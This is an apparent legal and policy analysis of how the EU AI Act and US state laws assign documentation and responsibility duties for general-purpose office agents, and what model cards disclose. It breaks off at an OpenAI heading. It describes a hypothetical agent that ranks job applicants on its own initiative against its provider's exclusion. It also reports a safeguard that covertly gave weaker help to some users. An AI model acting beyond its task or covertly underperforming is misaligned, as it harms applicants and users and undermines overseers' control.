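An employer that uses the agent to rank job applicants knows what the vacancy requires, who has applied and how earlier recruits have turned out. It knows much less about the agent. The provider may hold test results that would help, but Article 25(2) does not require it to share them. The provider may also never have tested how the agent ranks applicants, because it told customers not to use the agent for that.

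The firm could run its own tests on old applications, but a small employer has too few applications for this. If the agent shortlisted 15 of 30 men and 9 of 30 women, the gap could be due to bias or chance. The firm would need several hundred applications to tell which with any confidence.

Article 25(4) may give the firm a way to get the information. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies a system, model, tool or component for it to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Schnurr notes that this paragraph has no exception for suppliers that have forbidden high-risk use, and considers it unclear whether such a supplier could still owe cooperation. The firm could argue that the agent is now a component of its own recruitment system. The supplier could reply that the exception in Article 25(2) would be pointless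 if customers could avoid it so easily, and that nobody can oblige it to support a use its contract forbids.

The supplier has the better argument where the firm uses the agent as supplied, since the firm has not built it into anything else. The firm would then have all the provider's duties but no legal right to the information it needs to meet them. In practice the exclusion would work as a ban, because the firm could hardly complete an honest conformity assessment without that information.

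### One employee does it unnoticed

Now suppose management has made no decision. A member of the personnel team who is short of time gives the agent 60 CVs, asks it to rank them and passes on the top ten names. The manager assumes a person read the CVs.

The firm is still the deployer, because the employee uses the agent at work under the firm's authority. It is harder to say whether the firm has modified the intended purpose. That purpose is defined as what the provider specifies in its documents, and the employee has not changed those documents. The ranking could equally count as "reasonably foreseeable misuse".

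If the employee misused the agent, the firm remains the deployer of a system that is not high-risk. But if the employee's request changed the agent's purpose, the firm unknowingly became the provider of a high-risk system on Thursday afternoon and had already missed the conformity assessment. Article 25 does not define where misuse ends and a new purpose begins. A saved prompt, regular use or a manager's approval would each make a new purpose more plausible, but none of them appears in the text.

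Schnurr describes a milder case, in which a company licenses a general-purpose assistant for all its employees. The personnel staff still rank candidates by hand, but use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some have it compare candidates' skills, experience and degrees. Schnurr finds it unclear whether this is close enough to recruitment to make the company a provider, and has the same doubt about university teachers who have an assistant write exam questions and model answers but grade the exams themselves. Schnurr warns that a low threshold could turn many deployers into providers, contrary to the Act's aim of matching duties to risk.

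That is a fair concern, since few employers could carry out a conformity assessment every time someone pasted a CV into a chat window. But a high threshold would give employers a reason not to check what their staff do with the agent. An employer that discovered the practice, approved it and set rules for it would become a provider, while one that never checked would remain an ordinary deployer.

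In this version, the employee knows the most because they wrote the request and saw the ranking, but they have probably never read the provider's terms. The firm could find out from the agent's logs if it had a reason to look. The provider may see very little. Schnurr observes that the Act does not appear to require a party that changes a system to tell the original provider, and that it leaves open whether providers must monitor what customers do. A provider that serves many customers through an API, a connection between programs, may be unable to monitor them. The employee could therefore be the only one who ever knows about the ranking.

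### The agent ranks the applicants on its own initiative

In the last version, a manager tells the agent to fill a vacancy for a bookkeeper. The manager expects it to post the advertisement, answer questions and book interviews. The agent does all this. But 60 people apply and there are only eight interview slots, so it also reads the CVs, ranks the applicants and invites the top eight.

An authority could hold the firm responsible without much difficulty. Annex III covers recruitment and selection in general, and filling a vacancy is recruitment. On that view, the manager chose the high-risk use and left only the method to the agent. The firm could reply that booking interviews is not high-risk in itself, that the manager did not ask the agent to evaluate anyone, and that the agent took the step that made the use high-risk.

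The firm's argument becomes stronger as the instruction becomes vaguer. Suppose the manager had only told the agent to have the accounts ready by the end of the year. Nobody at the firm had recruitment in mind, but the agent found that the team was short-staffed, advertised for temporary help, and ranked the replies.

Article 25(1) applies to distributors, importers, deployers and other third parties. The agent is none of these, so it cannot take on duties by changing its own purpose. The provision applies only if a person or organisation modified the purpose, and it is doubtful that any did in the year-end example. Schnurr similarly describes Article 25(1)(c) as "not well-suited" to systems whose effective purpose emerges from their own behaviour, and suggests that new guidance could settle how the agent's provider and the organisation in whose environment the agent acts should share responsibility.

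The provider knew from testing how the agent tends to break up a task, but not about the accounts or the vacancy. The manager knew the goal and the firm had granted the permissions, but neither could tell that the agent would rank people as one of the steps. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, agents widen the information gaps that already exist between model companies, system providers and deployers. Here, though, neither party could have told the other about the ranking in advance, because the agent decided on it only after the applications had arrived.

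There are reasons to hold either the firm or the provider responsible. The firm gave the agent the goal and access to the mailbox, and it benefits from the work. It could have withheld permission to send invitations. The provider designed how the agent plans, and it can build in a check for all its customers that stops the agent before it evaluates people. A single firm may not know that such a check is needed.

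If the provider really excludes recruitment, it seems reasonable to expect its agent to respect that exclusion when the agent itself chooses the steps. In this version, the provider's own product has overridden the limit, rather than an employee who ignored the terms. An authority could use this as evidence that the exclusion was never genuine, which under the draft guidelines would make the agent high-risk and leave the duties with its provider. But the guidelines do not address this situation, and the argument would be harder to make if the agent violated the exclusion only rarely.

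### Whether memory, new tools or a new model amount to a substantial modification

A deployer who changes an agent can become its provider, even if the agent's purpose stays the same. This happens when the change is a substantial modification, which Article 3(23) defines as a change made after a system is on the market or in service that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or modify the purpose covered by that assessment. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment.

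The definition of substantial modification compares a system with the version that was assessed. An agent that is not high-risk has never had a conformity assessment, so there is nothing to compare it with. Connecting the office agent to the personnel database would therefore not be a substantial modification of a high-risk system, however much it increased what the agent could do to people. The duties would apply only if the agent's purpose changed.

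The test does matter if the provider chooses to support recruitment and has the agent assessed for it. The Schnurr paper draws on the Commission's Blue Guide for the rule of thumb that a change is substantial if it requires new safeguards because it goes beyond what the first risk assessment covered, adds a danger or worsens an existing one. Under the Blue Guide, providers also do not have to repeat tests on aspects that a change does not affect.

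Schnurr lists external tools, additional data sources and revised system prompts (standing instructions to the model) among the changes that may alter a system's risks. In one of the paper's examples, a retailer buys an assessed tool for ranking applicants to entry-level jobs. Its personnel department then uses the tool to evaluate existing employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings of candidates. Together these changes are likely to be substantial unless the first assessment covered them. By the same reasoning, letting the office agent search applicants' social media accounts would probably be a substantial change because it brings in a new kind of personal data, while giving it a better PDF reader normally would not.

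Changes to settings are harder to judge. In a variant of the retail example, the personnel department uses the vendor's controls to change the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. The code and training data stay the same, but different people get interviews. Schnurr leaves open whether this change is substantial.

In another variant, the vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version, which significantly affects the accuracy of the rankings. In Schnurr's analysis, the answer depends on whether the initial assessment anticipated such an update. Providers therefore have an incentive to define that assessment broadly. For example, a provider might plan to replace the model whenever a new one passes a fixed set of recruitment tests. The instructions to the deployer should then include this plan, because Article 13 requires them to list changes that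 the provider determined in advance. A plan without limits would be of little use, because the provider could claim to have foreseen any future model.

An agent with memory stores notes from earlier tasks and reads them in later ones. Under Article 43(4), when a system continues to learn after it goes on the market, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the initial assessment do not count as substantial. This rule fits a model that retrains itself, but is less certain to fit an agent whose model stays fixed while its notes grow. Those notes can still affect applicants in much the same way as retraining. If the agent records that the firm turned down three candidates with career breaks, it may start to rank such candidates lower.

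It makes sense to apply the same test to memory as to retraining. A provider that assessed the memory feature and limited what the agent may store about people has foreseen the ordinary growth of the agent's notes. Adding memory to an agent that had none, or letting it carry notes from one recruitment round to the next against the original plan, would be much closer to a substantial modification.

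Several minor updates can also add up to a substantial change. Schnurr suggests that the Commission's AI Office could consider checking for this periodically, while acknowledging that this would add to the compliance burden. A single permitted update can cause problems in other systems too. In the paper's hospital example, a vendor improves a system that scores patients' risk before surgery. Two other systems use those scores, and one of them may perform worse even though nobody has changed it. An office agent that receives CV data from another company's agent could fail in the same way.

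The answer also determines how long agents already on the market stay exempt from the high-risk rules. They lose the exemption when their design changes significantly, and under Recital 177 such a change is equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. A provider that calls every new model a routine update can therefore put off the high-risk duties, including those in Article 13, for a long time.

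### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 requires certain deployers to carry out a *fundamental rights impact assessment* before they start using a high-risk system. They must describe the processes in which they will use the system, for how long and how often, and the groups of people it is likely to affect. They must also set out the specific risks to those people, the arrangements for human oversight, and what they will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. The assessment could supply much of what a general agent's instructions lack, because the deployer knows what it will use the agent for.

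In November 2026 the AI Office produced a draft questionnaire for the fundamental rights impact assessment, with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. The European Commission invited comments until 15 January 2027 in *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, and looked for deployers willing to try the draft on one of their own systems. The questionnaire follows the structure of Article 27(1). Once it is final, deployers with a duty to carry out the assessment will have to use it and notify the market surveillance authority of the results. That duty starts on 2 December 2027.

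Most private companies will not have to complete the fundamental rights impact assessment. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*, the duty falls on public bodies, private entities that provide public services, and deployers of the systems in points 5(b) and (c) of Annex III, which concern creditworthiness and the assessment and pricing of life and health insurance. The Article exempts systems for critical infrastructure and does not cover systems that are high-risk only through product law.

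The firm in our example is an ordinary private employer, so Article 27 does not cover it even if it openly ranks applicants with a high-risk agent. A town hall that ranked the same 60 people with the same agent would have to do the assessment. Article 27 also does not cover deployers of agents that are not high-risk. Data protection law may require the firm to assess how the ranking affects applicants' privacy. The 2026 amendment lets deployers that have already done such an assessment refer to it or reuse parts of it, but does not extend Article 27 to more deployers.

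The assessment has limits even for the town hall. The town hall must describe the risks based on what the provider disclosed under Article 13, and describe oversight in line with the provider's instructions. If the disclosures and instructions cover only office work, the town hall has to work out the risks and the oversight for itself. Deployers must also update the assessment when they consider that one of its elements has changed, but an agent that moves from answering residents' letters to ranking job applicants may finish the ranking before anyone has considered whether an update is needed.

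The town hall could deal with this by treating its description as a limit. It would list the processes the agent may work in, restrict the agent's permissions to match, and revise the assessment before adding a new one. Article 27 does not require those restrictions, but without them the town hall could not be sure that its description remained accurate.

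## What must the maker of the underlying model disclose by law?

Article 13 helps the firm and the town hall only if the agent is high-risk. The AI Act also has rules for the general-purpose AI model inside the agent. These apply whatever the agent is used for, whether Monday's invoices or Thursday's job applicants, and they took effect much earlier, on 2 August 2025.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model usually qualifies as general-purpose if its developer used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) to train it and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission excludes models that do only one narrow task well, such as transcribing speech. A model that can run an office agent will almost certainly qualify. The Act presumes that a model trained with more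 than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models, and places further duties on its provider.

### Two sets of documents

Article 53(1) requires the model's provider to prepare separate documents for the authorities and for other companies (current text in the European Commission's *Article 53*).

Point (a) requires technical documentation on the model, including how the provider trained and tested it and the results of its evaluation. The provider must hand this over if the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises model providers, requests it for itself or for a national authority. Point (b) requires information for "providers of AI systems who intend to integrate" the model into their own systems, known as *downstream providers*. According to the European Commission's FAQ on the guidelines, model providers must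 supply this information without being asked.

Annexes XI and XII set the minimum contents of the documentation. Both begin with a general description of the model, including the tasks it is meant to perform, the types of system that can integrate it, and its acceptable use policy. Annex XI, which covers documentation for the authorities, also requires information on design choices, training, data, computing power and energy use. The detail can vary "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", according to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Annex XI*.

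Annex XII, which covers information for downstream providers, is more practical. The items listed in Prighter's *Annex XII* include the release date, the methods of distribution, the relevant software versions, and how the model can interact with external hardware or software. The last item comes closest to describing an agent, since the mailbox and web browser an agent might use are both external software.

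Point (b) also requires the documents to give downstream providers "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and to enable them to meet their own duties under the Act, though the model's provider may protect its trade secrets. This more general test could require more than the annex does.

The only document that Article 53(1) requires a provider to publish is a summary of the content used for training. A newspaper may want to use this summary to find out whether the provider trained on its articles, but the summary will not help an employer decide which jobs to give an agent.

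### The code of practice and its signatories

Article 53 does not specify how much detail is enough. The *code of practice*, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, gives some guidance. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. When the duties began in August 2025, the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and some smaller companies. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta had refused to sign.

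Gardhouse and colleagues seem to be mistaken in writing that compliance with the code provides a presumption of conformity with the Act. Article 53(4) reserves that presumption for harmonised standards, which do not yet exist for these duties, and the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025) acknowledges that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

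Companies that sign the code get easier treatment. Under its guidelines, the European Commission will focus on whether they follow the code, and it may count their commitments in their favour when it sets a fine. A company that does not sign has to explain how it complies by other means and can expect more requests for information. A company that opts out of one chapter loses the benefit for that chapter. xAI opted out of the transparency chapter, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the transparency duties.

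Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the model duties against both signatories and non-signatories. It can demand information, run its own evaluations of a model, require a provider to reduce risks or recall the model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

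### The Model Documentation Form

In the transparency chapter, signatories commit to having their documentation ready when they put a model on the EU market. They must keep it up to date and retain old versions for ten years. They must publish contact details so that downstream providers can request the documentation. Signatories have 14 days to supply any further information a downstream provider needs, barring exceptional circumstances. The chapter only encourages signatories to consider making any of the documentation public.

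The chapter comes with a template, the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, in which boxes beside each field show who may receive the answer. Signatories can use another format if it covers the same information. The table lists the fields most relevant to use, and two that downstream providers do not see.

| Field | What the model's provider enters | Suggested length | Recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
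| Acceptable use policy | A link or copy, or a statement that there is none | None given | AI Office, national authorities, downstream providers |
| Intended uses | *Either* the uses it intends *or* the uses it restricts or prohibits | 200 words | AI Office, national authorities, downstream providers |
| Types of AI system | *Either* the types that can integrate the model *or* the types that should not | Up to 300 words | AI Office, national authorities, downstream providers |
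| Technical means of integration | A general description of the instructions, infrastructure and tools needed | 100 words | Downstream providers only |
| Design of the training process | The main stages, the key choices and what the model is designed to optimise for | 400 words | AI Office, national authorities |
| Measures to detect identifiable biases | Any methods used to address biases in the training data | 200 words | AI Office, national authorities |

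The field on technical means uses the phrase "instructions for use" in a different sense from Article 13. Here it refers to instructions for a software developer connecting the model to a product, and does not cover advice to the person who later gives that product a task.

### How specific the answers have to be

The form accepts very general answers. Its examples of intended uses include "productivity enhancement", "data analysis", "scheduling" and "variety of natural language tasks", and a provider could complete the field by copying four of them. For the types of system, the examples include "autonomous systems" and "conversational assistants", so a provider could tell a downstream provider in two words that the model is suitable for agents. The field does not require the provider to state how long a task the model can manage, which tools it handles badly, or when it should stop and ask.

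The provider can also leave out the intended uses and list only what it restricts or prohibits. This is sensible for a general-purpose model, because a list of prohibitions is shorter and probably more accurate. A downstream provider would learn that it must not build a tool for ranking applicants, if the policy forbids that, but not whether the model performs well at the uses that remain. The option is also hard to reconcile with Annex XII, which requires the provider to state the tasks that the model *is* intended to perform and offers no alternative. A provider that lists only prohibitions has followed the code, but a court could still find that it has not met the annex.

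More seriously, the form has no field for test results or known limitations. Downstream providers learn from it what the model is for, what input it accepts, and how to connect it, but not how often it fails. Article 53 entitles them to a good understanding of the model's limitations, so a signatory that sends only the completed form may fall short of the Article. Downstream providers then have to request the missing information through the 14-day procedure.

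A company that builds a recruitment agent on another company's model may have to report, in its Article 13 instructions, how the agent performs for particular groups of people. The form has an entry on bias in the training data, but this company does not receive it, and there is no entry on bias in the model's output. The company can ask the model's provider for more, and it has a good argument that it needs the information to comply with the Act. But the code commits the provider only to supplying information and does not mention new tests. If the provider has never examined how its model ranks CVs, it can truthfully reply within the 14 days that it has nothing to send.

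### What the most capable models add

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) is relevant only to providers of models with systemic risk. It deals with agents more directly than the documentation form does, though it does not regulate AI systems as such.

Before releasing such a model, a signatory gives the AI Office a *model report*. This describes the model, how the provider expects people to use it, the risks the provider has assessed, and why it considers them acceptable. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, the provider has to test what the model can do in practice, including with tools and with "scaffolding", the software that lets a model plan and act over many steps. Asking the model single questions is not enough. The evaluations must be open-ended, so that they can reveal abilities nobody had thought to look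 for, and outside evaluators play a key role. In some respects, a buyer of an office agent would want this kind of testing.

The testing is aimed at systemic risks, however. Every signatory must assess four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others, but a risk qualifies only if it is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant effect on the EU market and can spread at scale. A tendency to rank older applicants too low would probably not meet the first condition, because much weaker models can show it too. The provider might therefore spend weeks watching its agent read email and operate a browser without checking what matters most to an employer.

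The buyer would see little of the results in any case. The full model report goes to the AI Office. Signatories publish a summary only if, and to the extent, needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information.

Signatories must also keep monitoring the model after release. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), they have to follow media reports, research papers and incident databases, and give downstream developers, users and third parties a clear way to report incidents. They must send the authorities a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, then updates every four weeks until the problem is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The firm with the office agent could therefore report a serious incident to the model's provider, but these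 reporting rules do not require the provider to warn the firm about incidents at other customers.

### The firm that buys a finished agent

Suppose the firm bought its office agent directly from the company that developed the model. In the European Commission's view, a company that puts its own model into its own system must meet the duties for both models and systems. The Act's definition of a downstream provider includes a company that builds on its own model, so under Article 53(1)(b) the developer owes the documentation to itself. The firm that bought the agent does not integrate the model into a system. It is a deployer, and Article 53 gives deployers no right to the documents.

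The firm is not much better off if it buys the agent from an independent company that licensed the model. That company receives the documentation, but Article 53 does not require it to pass anything on to its customers. It may not even be allowed to, because the Act's confidentiality rules cover the documentation.

The firm would be entitled to more information if it built the agent itself. If its own programmers connected a model to the mailbox and the shared folder and put the result into service under the firm's name, the firm would be a downstream provider. It could claim the documentation, ask for more, and complain to the AI Office if the model's provider refused. Article 89 gives downstream providers that right to complain but does not mention deployers. A firm that buys a finished agent because it has no programmers is therefore entitled to less information.

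The Commission's approach to open-source models shows that model information can be made public. Providers of free and open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from both sets of documents if they publish the model's parameters and information on its architecture and usage. In the Commission's view, the usage information must cover at least inputs and outputs, capabilities, limitations, and the technical means of integration. A deployer whose agent runs on a small open model may therefore find a public account of the model's limitations, but the Act doesn't guarantee one to a deployer whose agent runs on a closed model.

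Agent builders can also change a model before they sell it, and these changes may go undocumented. A company might train a licensed model further to make it better at using office software. The Commission treats that company as the provider of a modified model only if the change is significant, and its indicative threshold is a third of the computing power used for the original training. If the original training took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the company could use up to 10²⁵ more to make the model a better agent before it had to document the change under Article 53. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently reach the threshold, which it understandably set high to spare smaller developers. But this further training may affect how the agent behaves at work more than anything else does.

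An employer that has become a provider by using the agent to rank applicants in breach of the agent's terms, and that gets no help under Article 25(2), might try Article 53 instead. It could argue to the model's provider that it now provides a system containing the model. The argument is worth making but would probably fail, because Article 53(1)(b) refers to providers who *intend to integrate* the model, and here someone else has already integrated it.

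The Commission could require more information in the documents without a new law. Article 53(6) empowers it to amend Annexes XI and XII in light of technological developments, so it could add items on tool use, typical failures in long tasks, or the conditions under which a provider tested its model as an agent. Getting this information to deployers would be harder, because Article 53 itself determines who receives the documents, and amending an annex cannot change that.

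### California and New York

Two American states also require model developers to state what their models are for, and they make them do so in public. California's law, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires a "frontier developer" to publish a transparency report on its website before or at the same time as it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. The report must contain:

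- the developer's website and a way for people to contact it;
- the model's release date;
- the languages it supports and the kinds of output it produces;
- its intended uses;
- any "generally applicable restrictions or conditions" on its use.

A developer can include all this in a larger document, such as a system card or model card. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the role of outside evaluators.

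Since the report is public, the firm with the office agent can read it, even from Europe. But the law covers fewer models than the EU's does. It applies to frontier models, which are those that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, a thousand times the EU's rule of thumb for a general-purpose model. A developer that trains efficiently can produce a very capable agent below that threshold without having to publish a report.

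The duty to state intended uses also has less force than the rest of the law. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements only about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about compliance with their own safety frameworks. The ban does not cover a misleading account of a model's intended uses, although other laws, such as those against deceptive advertising, still apply. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish a compliant report, but the law sets no such penalty for smaller developers.

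New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 and a negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It replaces the original article with one that copies almost word for word California's threshold and its list of what a transparency report must contain. The maximum penalty for large developers rises to $3 million for repeat violations.

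New York's version could matter more for agents because it creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services that may consider additional publication requirements that would further safety and transparency. The office could in principle ask developers to explain what they mean by an intended use. However, the examples of possible requirements concern incidents and safety frameworks, so legislators probably did not have office work in mind.

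### Would "general-purpose assistance" be enough?

The developer of the model behind the office agent might write "general-purpose assistance" under intended uses and link to its usage policy.

A short, true statement of intended uses would probably satisfy the law in California and New York. Neither statute defines "intended uses" or sets a level of detail. Both define a foundation model as one designed for generality and adaptable to a wide range of tasks, so the legislators knew that developers would have no single use to report. Their main concern was catastrophe, and an Attorney General would hesitate to sue over a statement that is brief but true.

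There is still a respectable argument that "general-purpose assistance" is not an adequate description of intended uses. Every frontier model is by definition a foundation model, so the phrase is true of every model these laws cover and shows only that the law applies. Legislators who listed intended uses as a separate item presumably expected the answers to differ between models. The argument is strongest against a developer that advertises its model for particular jobs, such as writing software or operating a computer, because those are intended uses and a report that omits them is incomplete. A developer that really has no narrower use in mind could defend the phrase more easily.

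The item on restrictions is likely to be more useful to an employer. If the developer forbids all customers from using its model to make hiring decisions, it has to say so in the report, and the employee with 60 CVs could look it up.

In the EU, the phrase would fit the documentation form, whose examples are about as broad. It might not satisfy Article 53, because a downstream provider could object that it doesn't give them a real understanding of what the model can and cannot do. EU law therefore gives some companies a way to press for a better answer, which neither American statute does, but it does not require the answer to be public.

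A vague answer about intended uses has no automatic consequence for the model's provider under any of these laws, but a vague description of an agent can make the agent high-risk under the Commission's draft guidelines. A company that sells both the model and the agent has to keep the two descriptions consistent. The form requires its entry on intended uses to match the company's instructions, terms and sales materials, and an authority that found "general-purpose assistance" in that entry would have good reason to check whether the agent's materials contain any limits. Such a company may prefer the form's other option and list the uses it prohibits, including ranking job applicants.

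## What do model cards and system cards tell a deployer about use?

The firm with the office agent is not entitled to the documents that Article 53 reserves for downstream providers, but it can read what model developers publish. A *model card* is a short document describing a model's intended uses, tests and limits. A *system card* is a developer's longer report on a released model or product, mostly covering its capabilities, risks, tests and safeguards. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all publish such documents. The employee who wonders on Thursday whether the agent should rank 60 job applicants could open one within a minute.

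### A format for narrow models

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) introduced model cards, proposing that developers attach a one- or two-page record to every trained model they release. The proposal was a response to failures that surfaced only after companies had put models into use. For example, Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. The documentation for such models, where any existed, gave buyers very little warning of such problems.

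The proposed card has nine sections. One of them, "Intended Use", lists the main uses the developer had in mind, the main users, and out-of-scope uses. Mitchell and colleagues modelled the last entry on warning labels for food and toys. One of their sample warnings is "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or part of one). Much of the rest of the card depends on the intended use. The developer picks performance measures that suit that use, and looks at the use and its setting to decide which groups of people to report on separately. Article 13 depends on a known purpose in much the same way.

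"Model Cards for Model Reporting" gives two example cards, one of them for a smile detector. Its intended uses include adding cartoon smiles to photos and describing pictures to blind people. The card rules out detecting emotions, because the people who labelled the training photos judged only how faces looked. Tests by age and gender showed that the detector wrongly reported smiles on older men much more often than on any other group.

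The other card describes a classifier that scores online comments for toxicity. It is meant to support human moderators, not to moderate without them or to judge individuals. The first version did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the fifth did better. The one-page card would give someone running a comment section much of the information Article 13 requires: what the classifier is for, which comments an early version misjudged, and where to keep a person in charge.

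Mitchell and colleagues also let developers define the intended use broadly. This is harmless for a smile detector, but it can make the entry uninformative for a general-purpose model. In the template from *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026), developers state whether they tailored the model to specific tasks or built it "as a general-purpose tool". They are also asked for specific tasks and real-world examples, but a rushed developer may skip these.

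*Building Trust* (2024) also points out that the entry covers who should use a model and for what, but not how. The paper suggests including instructions for use and a list of known problems that the model's producer will not fix. Its example is a model with no protection against prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in text the model reads. A firm whose agent opens suppliers' emails needs that information at least as much as a list of uses.

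Even a thin card can help people choose a model. In interviews for *Interactive Model Cards* (2022), one practitioner described keeping six or seven cards open at once, mainly to rule models out. The interviews also showed that readers got confused when they had to combine a base model's card with the card for a fine-tuned version. The firm's employee, by contrast, wants to know whether to give this particular job to an agent the firm has already chosen.

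### From model cards to system cards

System cards have a similar name to model cards but a different subject. Much of a system card is evidence for the decision to release a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 begins its list of tests with those under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the release of a model to an assessment of how dangerous it could be. OpenAI assesses its models under a similar policy, the Preparedness Framework.

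Google publishes model cards and safety reports separately. Google DeepMind's index page, *Model cards*, describes the cards as "simple, structured overviews" and includes one for Gemini 4 Argon. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) addresses that model's dangers. It starts with safeguards, such as monitoring accounts after launch, then covers outside testing and the risk that people misuse the model for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or for cyberattacks.

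One practical reason for this change of subject is that developers can test a model for severe dangers without knowing its main use. For example, they can find out whether it could help someone make a weapon even if they don't know whether most customers use it for invoices or poetry. To find out whom a smile detector misjudges, a developer has to know where people will use it. Tests for severe dangers therefore survived the move to general-purpose models much better than tests of performance for particular groups in a particular use.

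### How many agents have a card of their own

A card that covers only the model leaves out an agent's tools, memory and permissions. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) selected 30 widely used general-purpose agents that were available by the end of 2025 and tried to fill in 45 fields of information on each. They used public information from websites, documentation, demonstrations and published papers, and did not test the agents themselves. A second annotator reviewed every entry. The companies had four weeks to send corrections, but only four gave substantive replies.

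Their main findings on safety documents were:

- Four agents had a system card of their own: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. (One of the paper's case studies counts only two, leaving out Codex and Claude Code.)
- Fifteen referred to a general AI safety framework, such as the Responsible Scaling Policy. For ten, the researchers found none.
- Twenty-five disclosed no results from internal safety tests.
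- Twenty-three had no public information on third-party testing. The researchers found such testing documented for three.
- Nine reported scores on benchmarks of capability.

Eight of the 45 fields concerned safety, which makes 240 entries for the 30 agents. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of these entries. Enterprise agents had the largest gaps, with 66% of their safety entries missing, compared with 44% for chat products. The firm in our example is likely to face these gaps, since an agent for reconciling invoices would probably come from the enterprise category. Companies in that category mostly treat safety as a matter of data security and compliance certificates. HubSpot, for instance, had an outside firm try to break into its Breeze agents but published neither the method nor the results.

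Eleven of the 30 agents, most of them enterprise products, were advertised for automating work in business functions such as human resources, sales and IT. Human resources covers more than recruitment, but the products whose marketing comes closest to hiring tend to have the least public information on safety.

These figures measure what companies publish. A company may test its agent thoroughly without publishing the results, or give paying customers a manual that the public can't see. Staufer and colleagues allow for this by recording "None found" where they found nothing, and "None" only where they could confirm that nothing existed. But a firm comparing agents before buying one has to rely mostly on public information.

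That record often concerns the model rather than the agent. For example, the online AI Agent Index's entry on a Google agent lists "None found" under sandboxing, which means running an agent in a closed-off environment, and part of the entry's evidence on risks comes from tests of the underlying model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Staufer and colleagues warn that such documents may falsely reassure buyers and regulators, because an agent's planning, tools and memory also affect how safely it behaves.

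Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) found a similar imbalance in an earlier edition of the index, *The AI Agent Index*, which covered 67 systems available in 2024. Of these, 70.1% had public documentation, but only 19.4% had a published safety policy and 9% had published external safety evaluations. The two editions don't show a trend, because the first included many academic projects and the second concentrated on prominent products.

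The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), applies a stricter test to companies that develop models, scoring them point by point on precise questions. In CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, Google gets no point on a question about the five largest sources of usage data from its own products that it used to build the model. Another question covers the names of web crawlers and how website owners can opt out. Such answers help researchers and publishers more than they help an employer with CVs to screen.

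### Anthropic: general use, with exceptions

The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as one model with different levels of safeguards. Fable is "available for general use", with safeguards that block certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. "General use" is about as broad a purpose as "everyday office work". The restrictions are more specific, but because they concern severe dangers, they can alert a laboratory that its staff may run into refusals without giving a personnel department any information about ranking applicants.

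An earlier card in the same series warned that Anthropic had limited the effectiveness of Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, for people developing competing AI models, for example when they asked for help with training infrastructure. According to the passage as quoted in a Hacker News discussion, *System Card*, these safeguards would "not be visible to the user", unlike those for biology and cybersecurity. An engineer could have received deliberately weaker help without knowing it, so any affected customer would have wanted the warning.

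Two days after the release, Anthropic revised the card. The change log in a copy of Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* describes a replacement safeguard, which passes such requests to one of the company's Opus models. Article 13 would require a provider to disclose a limit like the original one, because it is a known circumstance that affects accuracy. Anthropic did disclose it, but in a card that is 319 pages long, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong. The reviewer, who reads these cards regularly, admits to skipping parts.

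The same revision corrected smaller errors. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 had named the wrong effort setting as the best one for Vending-Bench, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending business. Someone who had chosen a setting from the first version would have had to notice the change log to learn of the correction. A long card can also be incomplete. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, lists the model's architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed.

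### OpenAI: failure rates in office work

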